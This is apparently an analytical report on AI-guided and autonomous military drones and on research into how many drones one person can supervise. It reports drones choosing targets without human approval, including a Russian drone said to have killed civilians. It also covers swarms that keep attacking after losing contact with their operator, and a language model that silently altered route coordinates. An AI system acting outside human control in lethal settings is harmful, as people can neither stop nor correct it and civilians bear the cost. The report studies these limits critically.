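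Jajcay's record of his team's sorties allows a rough check of the 70 to 80 per cent success rate that CSIS gives. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's drones. If terminal guidance had saved all of these and they had hit their targets, but about one in five of their charges had still failed to explode, the success rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 per cent. That is close to a best case, because jamming brings down some drones before there is a target to lock on to. Guidance would also have turned some of the team's ordinary misses into hits, but 70 to 80 per cent still looks optimistic for cheap drones with unreliable parts.

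"Success" is also loosely defined here. CSIS explains that operators expect a guided drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily destroy it. The figure would be lower if it counted only destroyed targets.

A soldier can learn to select a target and switch on the guidance in half an hour, but with the VGI-9 the pilot still has to fly to the area, cope with jamming and find the target first. Drone schools therefore teach manual flying alongside the autonomous modes. The saving in training time should be largest where software also handles stabilisation and transit, because new pilots then have little manual flying left to learn.

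### What has changed since mid-2025?

Stepanenko concluded in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target, and the drones had trouble following moving ones. Both armies had put their effort into fibre-optic drones instead.

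This account is much gloomier than the one CSIS had published three months earlier. Both could be right if the high success rates describe drones that got close enough to lock on, while the manufacturer was counting those that never did. In 2024 Ukraine also began buying only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, roughly 0.5 per cent of the 2 million or so drones of all kinds it built that year.

Ukraine has since tested drones for two of the weaknesses the manufacturer described. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* reports a trial that the ministry ran in September 2026 with Brave1, the state defence-technology organisation. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company needed two hits in at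 most three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

This is better evidence than a manufacturer's own estimate, because every company faced the same task and the buyer set the rules. But it involved at most 21 flights, too few to pin down the hit rate. If every drone had a 75 per cent chance of hitting, about 84 per cent of companies would pass, which is close to the actual result. If the chance were only 60 per cent, six or more of the seven would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. There is also no mention of jamming, decoys or bad weather in the published conditions. The trial shows that several companies can now make a drone follow a moving vehicle from a useful distance, but it does not establish how often such drones succeed in combat.

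The ministry also says that successful strikes using AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gives no starting number, so the actual number of strikes is unclear. Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to hit targets. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026), and NPR reports that dozens of military units already use the Lupynis.

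These numbers show that the technology has spread widely, but not what share of drones have it. In Kakissis's *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, says Ukraine will make more than 7 million FPVs this year. Even 700,000 guided drones would be only a tenth of that.

The change is most noticeable behind the front line. ISW counted 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March, and a journalist cited by Forsal.pl credits the Hornet with much of the campaign's success. By July, Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) described autonomous drones "pummeling" Russian supply lines. Trucks on roads are fairly easy targets for the software because they are large, stand out from their surroundings and face less jamming than a trench at the front.

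### Russian drones that choose their own targets

Russia's progress was uneven at first. It already had the Lancet, and in May 2025 it began mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. That month, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert described a more independent Russian drone, which, according to Stepanenko, navigates by the terrain below and detects, classifies and selects targets without needing an operator to approve the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in groups of two to six that received no orders from a pilot on the final choice of target.

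This drone, which Stepanenko does not name, closely resembles the V2U. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the V2U can recognise targets and guide itself to them, and that some versions do reconnaissance or correct artillery fire. It can stay in the air for up to two hours, much longer than an FPV, so it has time to search an area after reaching it. The article also reports that a Ukrainian unit shot one down with interceptor drones.

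Russian officials now present this kind of autonomy as a priority. Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026) reported that Deputy Defence Minister Yevkurov said in August 2026 that Russian forces were making more use of FPVs that find and strike targets by themselves. A week later, RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser, had admitted that Russia was ahead. He named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya, a cheap attack drone, and said that Russian software could recognise a soldier by his weapon. He added that Ukraine did not yet use this technology on a large scale.

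Sputnik and RT are Russian state outlets with an interest in making the country's weapons sound advanced. However, Lee also says that Russia is attacking the city of Zaporizhzhia with AI-equipped Molniyas. Recognition errors are a real danger there, since Dubow (2026), in the opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, says that a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in the city on 6 July and killed three civilians.

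Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that a human still decides on each strike. That fits the Lupynis well, but it is harder to reconcile with Brown's account of the Hornet, or with the FPVs that the ministry has confirmed select targets after leaving a carrier drone. Russia may have more drones that choose targets, but both countries have built them.

### Is autonomy worth the price?

Chulyk estimates that an AI drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, and compares it with a pilot-flown night FPV at about $700. The cheaper drone already has automatic lock-on, so he is comparing two levels of automation rather than an autonomous drone with a fully manual one.

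Lock-on is cheap. The Fourth Law's module cost between $50 and $100 in early 2025. Adding $100 to a $600 drone raises its price by a sixth, which pays for itself if the success rate rises from 43 per cent to just over 50, a far smaller gain than the one CSIS reports.

Full autonomy is harder to justify on the price of the drone alone. If a $700 drone with lock-on succeeds 75 per cent of the time, each success costs about $930. A $2,000 drone would cost more than twice as much per success even if it never failed. If heavy jamming cuts the cheaper drone's success rate to 20 per cent, each success costs $3,500. A $2,000 drone would then be cheaper per success if it succeeded at least 58 per cent of the time, and a $3,000 drone if it succeeded at least 86 per cent of the time. Sine, which sells the automation, argues that in difficult missions one automated FPV can replace up to ten simpler drones,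 which would easily cover the difference in price.

An autonomous drone that costs $1,300 more than a piloted one may still be worth the money if it frees a trained pilot for another mission. It may not be if the same people still have to carry it forward, arm it and wait for the next, so the savings depend on whether one crew can keep several of these drones working at once.

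## How is one person running several drones in practice?

Ukrainian crews already keep several drones working at once, though in much smaller groups than publicity about swarms suggests. They do it in three main ways. A pilot can take over drones in turn as each one nears its target, have them wait in the air until a target appears, or give a group a goal that software divides among the drones. In all three, one person commands the aircraft, always with other people's help.

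### Taking over drones in turn

Lasar's Group uses the simplest arrangement, in which one pilot connects to each of up to five bombers just long enough to line up its strike. The pilot never flies more than one drone at a time, so needs much the same skills as before. The new difficulty is spacing out the bombers' arrivals. If each strike takes four minutes, the bombers need to arrive four minutes apart, because if all five arrived together, the last would have to wait 16 minutes near the target, where Russian troops can shoot at it. A problem with one strike also delays every bomber behind it.

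Taking turns works because a bomber on a long flight needs little attention, but ground robots need much more. Euromaidan Press reports that robots from the Ukrainian company DevDroid drive themselves only across short stretches with no radio link, because front-line tracks are cratered and unmarked. The operator then has to take back control, which leaves little time to look after a second robot.

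Reconnaissance lies somewhere in between. Sine Engineering says its navigation modules let one operator run several Mavics, but someone still has to watch the video while each drone is at its observation point. The modules therefore save the operator more time when the drones observe at different times than when they all observe at once.

Lasar's Group has not published a count of the whole crew, which could shrink much less than the number of pilots. Suppose each bomber used to need its own pilot and two other people to arm and maintain it. A raid by five bombers would then have taken 15 people. If one pilot can now fly all five and the support crew stays the same, the raid would take 11 people, about a quarter fewer, although the number of pilots has fallen by four-fifths.

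### Having drones wait for a target

Sine's Pasika system is more useful when the targets' locations aren't known in advance, because its FPV drones circle in the area until the operator assigns them a target.

This moves the slow work to before the target appears. In the best conditions, Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to strike. When a drone is already armed and circling nearby, the operator only has to choose the target and send the drone in. An operator with the call sign Samosud, from the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, says in The Straits Times that Pasika has been highly effective at stopping massed Russian assaults. Crews sending drones one at a time might have been too slow to stop them. This is a first-hand account of combat use, but it includes no figures.

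Drones drain their batteries while they wait in the air for others to launch, which limits how many a small crew can fly at once. If one explosives engineer takes five minutes to arm each drone, the first has been flying for 15 minutes by the time the fourth takes off. A second engineer would shorten the gap but add a person to the crew. If no target appears, the crew must either land an armed drone or lose it.

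The Straits Times and *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* both describe Pasika in combat, but neither counts the people working with the operator. The Straits Times' figure of up to six people for one small drone is a rough guide to how many were needed before, though it doesn't come from the same mission. Pasika clearly reduces the number of pilots per drone, but it may not reduce the number of people who carry, arm and launch each one.

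Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Developing AI-Driven Drone Swarms to Counter Russian Shaheds* reports that Ukrainian companies are developing something similar for interceptors. They are working on letting one operator control several interceptors and on getting interceptors to coordinate attacks among themselves. Brave1 says control by one operator is closer to deployment. It would help with the massed Shahed raids that now leave air defence short of crews for a few minutes at a time.

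### Giving a group a goal

Software from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, takes over some of the coordination as well as the flying. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a typical mission with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator chooses an area for the drones to search, looks at targets marked in the reconnaissance video and orders a strike. The software then calculates when each bomber should attack, based on its distance to the target, remaining battery and remaining bombs. The bombers keep attacking until the software detects that the target has been destroyed.

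The operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, which makes the radio link harder for the enemy to disrupt. But an order to abort could wait up to a minute, during which a drone flying at 60 km/h covers a kilometre.

Swarmer is the only one of the three systems with published crew counts from before and after the software's use. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, says in Defense One's *This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming* that the software cuts the number of operators for a mission from nine to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. A mission with "one operator for three drones" therefore still has one person per drone. He does not say how many drones the nine people flew, but if they also flew three, the crew has fallen from three people per drone to one.

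Even the count of three people may be too low. Each bomber can carry up to 25 small bombs, and none of the three job titles covers loading as many as 50 bombs, changing batteries or guarding the position. Either the three people also do this work, or others do it and aren't counted.

Kupriienko told Defense One that front-line users had carried out more than 70,000 operations with Swarmer's software, and Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, gives a later figure of more than 100,000 missions since April 2024. But Kupriienko says cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread, so many of those missions probably involved little or no coordination between drones. Better evidence of real use comes from a Ukrainian officer quoted in *Drone Swarms Go to War*, whose unit had used the technology more than 100 times.

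The company designed its software for up to 690 drones, but the largest successful test it has reported used 25. Radio links are one obstacle to larger groups. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every drone has information about all the others. Three drones form three pairs, 25 form 300, and 690 form nearly 238,000. The drones don't need a separate link for each pair, because they can pass messages along, but the messages all have to share the same few channels. Some Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times in early 2026 thought mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, largely for this reason.

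Russia's V2U avoids some of the radio traffic by using its camera. Each drone in a group has a different wing colour that marks its place in the order of attack. A drone with red wings might take the most important target and one with orange wings the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange one attacks that target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack too early and draw the others after it.

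Larger groups may also change what the operator decides. In Swarmer's three-drone mission, a person orders each strike. In an interview with the outlet NV, quoted by Kryzhanivska, Kupriienko described a mission in which ten drones search an area for tanks or jamming equipment and attack what they find. He says that whoever assigns the task remains responsible for ensuring that no civilians are in the area, as with rocket artillery. He also says that an operator can step in when one drone goes wrong, but cannot do so with a swarm. Swarmer has recently been preparing its software for groups of ten or more FPVs. If crews use these groups as he describes, the operator will approve an area and a type of target, but not each strike.

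### Trials and demonstrations

The American military held a live-fire test at Camp Blanding in Florida on 8 January 2026. An official told DefenseScoop that one operator commanded three types of armed FPV drone, which struck inflatable tanks almost simultaneously, and that a fourth drone acted as the leader (*U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm*, 2026). The test was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon project for trying out AI in combat units, but the official did not say whether or how the drones used AI.

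Auterion (2026), which supplied the swarm software, says the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, the division of targets and terminal guidance. Three hits on stationary decoys are too little evidence for the company's conclusion that the test proved swarm tactics are "operational, not theoretical". Auterion also calls the setting contested, but it describes no jamming or enemy fire.

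The accounts also differ on who chose the targets. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says the leader drone would identify what to hit. Auterion said a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026). Both could be true if the leader drone found the tanks and the operator then picked them on a screen. Chip.pl reports that each drone still tries to finish its task if the operator loses contact. A person who has authorised a strike may therefore be unable to call it off.

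At Camp Blanding, too, "single operator" described work involving more than one person. Special operations troops, Marines and Air Force bomb-disposal specialists took part, but the accounts do not give the total number of participants.

In another American exercise, Auterion helped soldiers prepare a swarm of 20 drones in less than a week. In the engagement that Auterion describes in detail, the operator marked vehicles on the screen, and the drones carried out simulated attacks on four of them without further input. The exercise shows that soldiers can learn the controls quickly, but it doesn't show that one person can direct 20 attacks.

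Britain has made more modest claims. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gave the British Army a test bed of eight drones, and by September 2026 the army had completed eight weeks of experiments with it. Dstl has not published how many people ran the drones. Two industry teams, one led by BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, supplied competing systems for the wider project. Dstl emphasises reconnaissance. The army plans more trials in 2026 and 2027.

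The largest numbers come from China. In January 2026, state television showed a test by the National University of Defence Technology and said one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). Several vehicles launched the fixed-wing drones at the same time. DroneXL (2026) treats this as proof of mass coordination on a scale the United States has not shown in public. The broadcast is evidence that the university can launch that many aircraft together, but it does not show what the soldier did or whether the drones could have found and attacked defended targets.

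Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that the Chinese state-owned company CETC claims one person can control 96 drones. According to SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, the system uses launchers that carry 48 drones each, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Launching 96 drones together therefore takes four vehicles. With just one person in each, the operator would need three colleagues, not counting anyone who reloads the launchers. That would still be 24 drones per person, far more than any Ukrainian system achieves, if the drones work as CETC says. CETC's engineers also said on state television that the drones can finish a mission together with no signal, in which case the operator would start the attack but not control it.

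Russia's state defence group, Rostec, says one operator could control up to ten attack drones under a concept based on its Supercam aircraft, according to UNITED24 Media.

The table below gives the number of drones in each group and separates combat use, trials and claims. Dstl's eight drones and Auterion's 20 may have had more than one operator.

| System | Used in combat | Flown in a trial | Claimed by the maker or state television |
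|---|---|---|---|
| Lasar's Group bombers | Up to 5 | – | – |
| Pasika | "Several" | – | – |
| Swarmer | Usually 3 | Up to 25 | 690 |
| Swarm Forge test | – | 4, of which 3 attacked | – |
| Dstl test bed | – | 8 | – |
| Auterion exercise | – | 20 | – |
| Rostec concept | – | – | 10 |
| CETC system | – | – | 96 |
| Chinese university test | – | – | More than 200 |

### Tasking drones in plain language

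An operator who commands several kinds of drone may have to learn several sets of controls. The Pentagon wants to replace these with spoken or written English. Its planned Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator software would turn a person's order into tasks for a mixed group of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, opened a competition to build it on 13 January 2026, with prizes of up to $100 million. In the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan says people should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want instead of "clicking through menus".

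The competition was planned to run for six months in five phases, and the later ones include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. It has taken longer than that. On 19 November the Pentagon said it had "advanced" the programme and would publish the results when the competition ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

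According to Breaking Defense, one example order in the competition's guidance tells vehicles to "hold position, conserve battery, and wait for further tasking" unless a threat crosses a boundary called Line Bravo. Software has to do several things to carry out that order, and it can get each of them wrong.

If the operator speaks the order, the software must first turn the sound into text. Speaking leaves the operator's hands and eyes free, but gunfire and engines make words harder to pick out. If the software transcribes the name of the line incorrectly, the vehicles may watch the wrong one.

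Next, a language model converts the text into commands that the vehicles' software can carry out. AI Spectrum India reports that competitors must translate speech into a universal command format, choose actions from a "playbook" for each type of vehicle, and keep logs for later review. Language models are most useful at this stage because people word the same order in many ways, and a conventional program would need a rule for each wording.

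However, the example order does not specify what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses the line, such as report it, follow it, retreat or attack. Soldiers would probably know from their briefing, but the software has to find the answer in its stored instructions, ask the operator, or guess. In *Team Players*, Strachan warns that language models tend to fill gaps with assumptions, and that a small difference in wording can change what an order means. Strachan also quotes another official example, which begins "Shadow that vessel". The software can follow the right ship only if it can identify which one the speaker means.

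Playbooks can also introduce errors. If the order is to hold a line and save power, a quadcopter can't fully do both, because hovering drains its battery. Landing would save power but might block its camera's view of the line. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it has to circle. The operator may think all the drones are hovering when half of them are on the ground.

Finally, the vehicles have to detect the threat, and they can make the same recognition errors as ordinary targeting software. They may also be out of contact when the threat appears. The guidance therefore requires the display to show accurately which links are working and what the vehicles will do by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control".

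In *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan used a language model to direct three drones on a search. An operator could type "yellow come home, reassign 25-28 to blue", and the model would turn this into two commands, one to recall the yellow drone and one to give points 25 to 28 on its route to the blue drone. If the model instead took "25-28" to mean only points 25 and 28, the command would still be valid, but no drone would search points 26 and 27.

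The system worked in two of its four live flights, although one drone missed its last point in the wind and did not return automatically. In the most successful flight, the drones carried out an unplanned request of this kind from the operator. In the other two flights, the model did not take control after take-off because it classed the safety conditions as unmet. The researchers suspected an error in the altitude data. The operator responded by repeating the command. Each drone also had its own safety pilot, so flying three drones took at least four people.

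*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) tested a civilian system in simulation. A user typed one sentence, such as a request to check houses for a fire, and the software planned routes for up to five drones. The drones found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. In an earlier prototype, language models wrote the code that calculated the routes, and one rescaled the map coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The researchers fixed this by moving the calculation into ordinary code that the model could call but not change.

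Some American defence officials want a similar limit for weapons. According to The Decoder, they told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands but not control how drones behave. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commands in the competition. The limit would prevent errors like the shifted routes, but fixed code would still send the drones to the wrong place if the model mistranslated the order.

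One safeguard is for the software to read the order back or ask when something is unclear. Ludwig and colleagues gave their model a way to request clarification. But each question takes some of the operator's attention, and when the enemy has jammed the link, the software can't ask. Breaking Defense describes the aim as an orchestrator that can adapt its plan without asking for new instructions. One person can command more drones if the software asks less often, but it then has to guess more.

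### Has anyone measured the workload?

The Pentagon has probably measured operator workload in its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator competition, but it has not published the results. Evaluators considered whether each entry reduced the operator's workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL working on uncrewed systems, says the programme is building tools that "cut operator workload", but gives no figure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, measured workload in its earlier OFFSET swarm exercises.

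Lasar's Group, Sine, Swarmer and Dstl have not published workload measurements for their systems either. The before-and-after crew counts are not a substitute, because a cut from nine people to three might mean that software has taken over two-thirds of the work or that three people are now working much harder.

Sautenkov and colleagues tested their system in simulation, without human participants. Each mission needed one written sentence from the user, whether the system sent one drone or five. Missions returned a median of 37 images, and in the wildfire scenario typically only 57 per cent of the images showed the fire. Someone would have to look through all of them, so a test of operator workload that counted only the orders given would miss most of the work.

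## How many drones can one person supervise?

One person can supervise from one to about a hundred drones. The number depends mainly on how long each drone can work alone and how much attention it needs when it can't. Engineers estimate the number with a simple formula, but experiments usually show that the estimate is too high.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of drones or robots one person can run at an acceptable level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two lengths of time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator stops attending to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what to do and give the order.

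Suppose a drone works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. It takes up one minute in every 11, so one person has time for 11 such drones. In general:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

NT/IT is the number of other drones the operator can serve while the first one works alone. The 1 is the first drone.

A hand-flown FPV has almost no neglect time, because it crashes or drifts off course within seconds if the pilot stops steering. Its fan-out is therefore 1. Olsen and Wood make the same point in *Fan-out* by noting that nobody can drive two cars at once.

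Terminal guidance makes a drone more likely to hit its target, but it barely increases the number of drones one pilot can fly. An FPV flying 5 km at 60 km/h is in the air for five minutes. If software takes over for the last 500 metres, the pilot is free for 30 seconds, and fan-out rises from 1 to 1.1. For one pilot to handle two such drones, software would have to fly at least half of the journey, including much of the transit.

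The result is very different for a bomber on a long flight. If it flies itself for 25 minutes each way and the pilot needs four minutes to line up the strike, its fan-out is 50/4 + 1, or 13.5. Lasar's Group gives one pilot no more than five bombers. A shortage of ready aircraft or people to arm them may explain part of the gap, but the formula is also incomplete.

### Adding the time drones spend waiting

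The formula assumes that each drone needs help just as the operator finishes with another. In practice, two drones may need help at once, or the operator may not notice that a drone is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, waiting one minute cuts the fan-out from 11 to 6, and waiting three minutes cuts it to 3.5. The table applies the formula to different kinds of drone, using the flight times assumed above.

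| Drone | NT (minutes) | IT (minutes) | WT (minutes) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Worked example with some waiting | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Worked example with more waiting | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Hand-flown FPV | About 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| FPV with terminal guidance | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Bomber in long transit | 50 | 4 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Bomber with long waits | 50 | 4 | 8.5 | 5 |

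Average workload can also understate the busiest moments. One pilot may have enough time for five bombers over a whole flight, but if they all reach their targets at once, four have to wait.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulator to measure waiting times. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Most had military or flying experience, but none had operated real military drones. The drones followed a planned route by themselves, and the operator had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. There were seven such events in the easier half-hour session and 13 in the harder one.

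The participants used four versions of the software, with three people on each. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a timeline. A third also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. In the most automated version, an on-the-loop design, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds.

In the harder session, including waiting time cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 per cent with the most automated software and by up to 67 per cent with other versions. Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed a problem. Such waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when a drone waited for the operator to finish with another. Some participants forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, and others let a drone fly into a danger zone. Quicker controls would not have helped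 much, because the operators did not know they needed to use them.

Unexpectedly, people using the version that warned of busy periods became so absorbed in fixing future schedule clashes that they lost track of what the drones were doing at the time. Only three people used each version, too few to rank the four designs reliably. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the 67 per cent cut is in a calculated maximum, and nobody observed operators failing with larger fleets.

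### How busy should an operator be?

An operator at the maximum fan-out is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In the ten-minute example, each drone takes one-eleventh of the operator's time. Seven drones keep the operator busy 64 per cent of the time and eight 73 per cent, so the 70 per cent threshold cuts the limit from 11 to seven even if no drone has to wait. A computer simulation in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, also provided evidence that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

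By contrast, *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* finds that the largest team a person can manage is always at least as big as the fan-out formula predicts. A likely reason is that neglect times vary, so sometimes all 11 drones are working well and the operator has nothing to do. A twelfth drone would use some of that spare time, so the team would get more done, although each drone would wait longer on average.

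Robots that survey an area, the task simulated in that work, can wait longer for the operator because a stopped robot mostly loses time. Waiting is riskier for attack drones, so the same operator could manage more survey robots than attack drones, even if both needed attention equally often.

### Why operators do not leave drones alone for long

The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, although it probably rises with the number of drones. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: working out which robot needs help, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer with more robots. If each extra drone added six seconds to every interaction in the ten-minute example, the fan-out would fall from 11 to about seven.

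Neglect time is hard to measure too. Olsen and Wood first tried giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. These times were much longer than people actually left the robots alone. Operators saw dead ends ahead and stepped in early. They also set short, safe goals because they didn't trust the robots to solve small problems by themselves.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, built a new model around this difference. They replaced neglect time with two quantities: how long a robot can work by itself, and how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the highest possible fan-out. The more the operator misjudges that ability, the further the actual fan-out falls below the limit. In their experiment, the two most commonly used fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could manage, and the new model was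 more accurate.

The older formula is enough to show why the operator's estimate matters. Suppose a drone can work alone for 10 minutes, but a cautious operator checks it after four. If each check takes a minute, the operator has time for five drones instead of 11. Even if the drone could work alone for 20 minutes, the operator would still have time for only five if they kept checking every four. An overconfident operator who returns to the 10-minute drone after 15 minutes may find that it has been stuck for five.

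A follow-up study, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the new model's advantage in a different setting. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reported the same result across three experiments and concluded that autonomy alone does not determine how many robots a person can run. This is a particular problem for drone units. If drones need new software every six to twelve weeks, as Drake says, operators may have little time to learn what one version can do before the next arrives.

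Operators can command drones as a group instead of attending to each one separately. Perkins finds that this is necessary for large numbers of drones but makes individual drones harder to see and direct. Swarmer's founder also described this drawback.

### How researchers measure workload

Fan-out does not measure effort. Two people may each keep five drones working, though one is comfortable and the other is close to exhaustion. Researchers can measure effort in several ways, but each method misses part of it.

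The most common measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often average the six ratings into one score. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people operating a swarm by remote control gave an average score of 11.87 on a 21-point scale. The average fell to 9.66 with an interface that took over some of the low-level control, although the time limit was the same. A workload score therefore depends on the controls as well as on the number of robots.

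The questionnaire's main weakness is that people complete it after the mission. One score for a half-hour mission can't show that the operator was bored for 25 minutes and overwhelmed for five. Asking for ratings during the mission, for example every ten minutes, shows more of how workload changes, but it interrupts the operator and can still miss short peaks. Operators are also least able to answer when they are busiest.

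Another approach is to use measures of performance, such as reaction times and errors. But people can often keep their performance up by trying harder, so these measures may look normal until shortly before an operator stops coping. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, to see how much attention they have left.

Sensors can record heart rate, breathing, eye movements or brain activity without interrupting the operator. *Applications of Machine Learning in Assessing Cognitive Load* (2025), a review of 38 studies, reports that software can classify workload from such data with an accuracy of up to 98 per cent. However, researchers usually train the software on questionnaire scores or on the planned difficulty of the task, so the accuracy figure shows how closely the software matches those measures, which can themselves be wrong.

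Lost situation awareness, the main cause of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, seems to be harder to detect. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of robot teamwork, describes a system that used eye tracking and behaviour to judge whether an operator's awareness was high or low. It was right 74 per cent of the time in a simulation with only two robots. Guessing would be right about half the time if the two states were equally common.

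### One commander and about 100 vehicles

The strongest evidence that one person can supervise very large numbers of drones comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which developed swarms of small drones and ground robots for use in cities. At its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one team recorded the workload of the people commanding its swarm. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. All three worked for organisations that helped build the system.

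Two commanders generally took turns. Both had been developing the system since 2017 and used it for three to eight hours a week. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the site with the vehicles moving around it. The commander launched parts of a plan prepared in advance or gave orders such as "survey this building". Software then chose suitable vehicles and planned their routes, so the commander did not have to steer them. Drones flew home by themselves when they finished a task.

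The researchers collected data on twelve shifts. Because of rain, four took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles. On the eight outdoor shifts, the team had between 27 and 140 real vehicles available and often added simulated ones. Both commanders worked at the same time only on the shift with 140 real vehicles.

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles. On 16 November, one commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated ones, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, but they were not necessarily all moving at once. The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out orders at the same time, all simulated.

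The researchers estimated workload using a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, along with a microphone and a noise meter. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 reached that level, or 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2 per cent). That is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours.

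Four of the twelve shifts had no overload, while two shifts by the same commander accounted for more than half of it. On 16 November, important visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible moving at once. The commander was overloaded in 16 per cent of the estimates made while the visitors were there, and in about 5 per cent after they left.

On 17 November, strong winds and repeated network failures disrupted the exercise. The longest overload of all, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came during a restart, when the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles and the system kept failing. Less than half an hour later, the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range even with more than 100 simulated vehicles, which were now working properly.

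The commanders' accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when selecting vehicles one by one because the software could not be trusted to choose them. Real and simulated drones were mixed at the time, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people working nearby. On another occasion, the vehicles' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and the commander described the team as "flying blind". In Ukraine, jamming could cause the same problem every day.

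### How far does the OFFSET result apply to combat?

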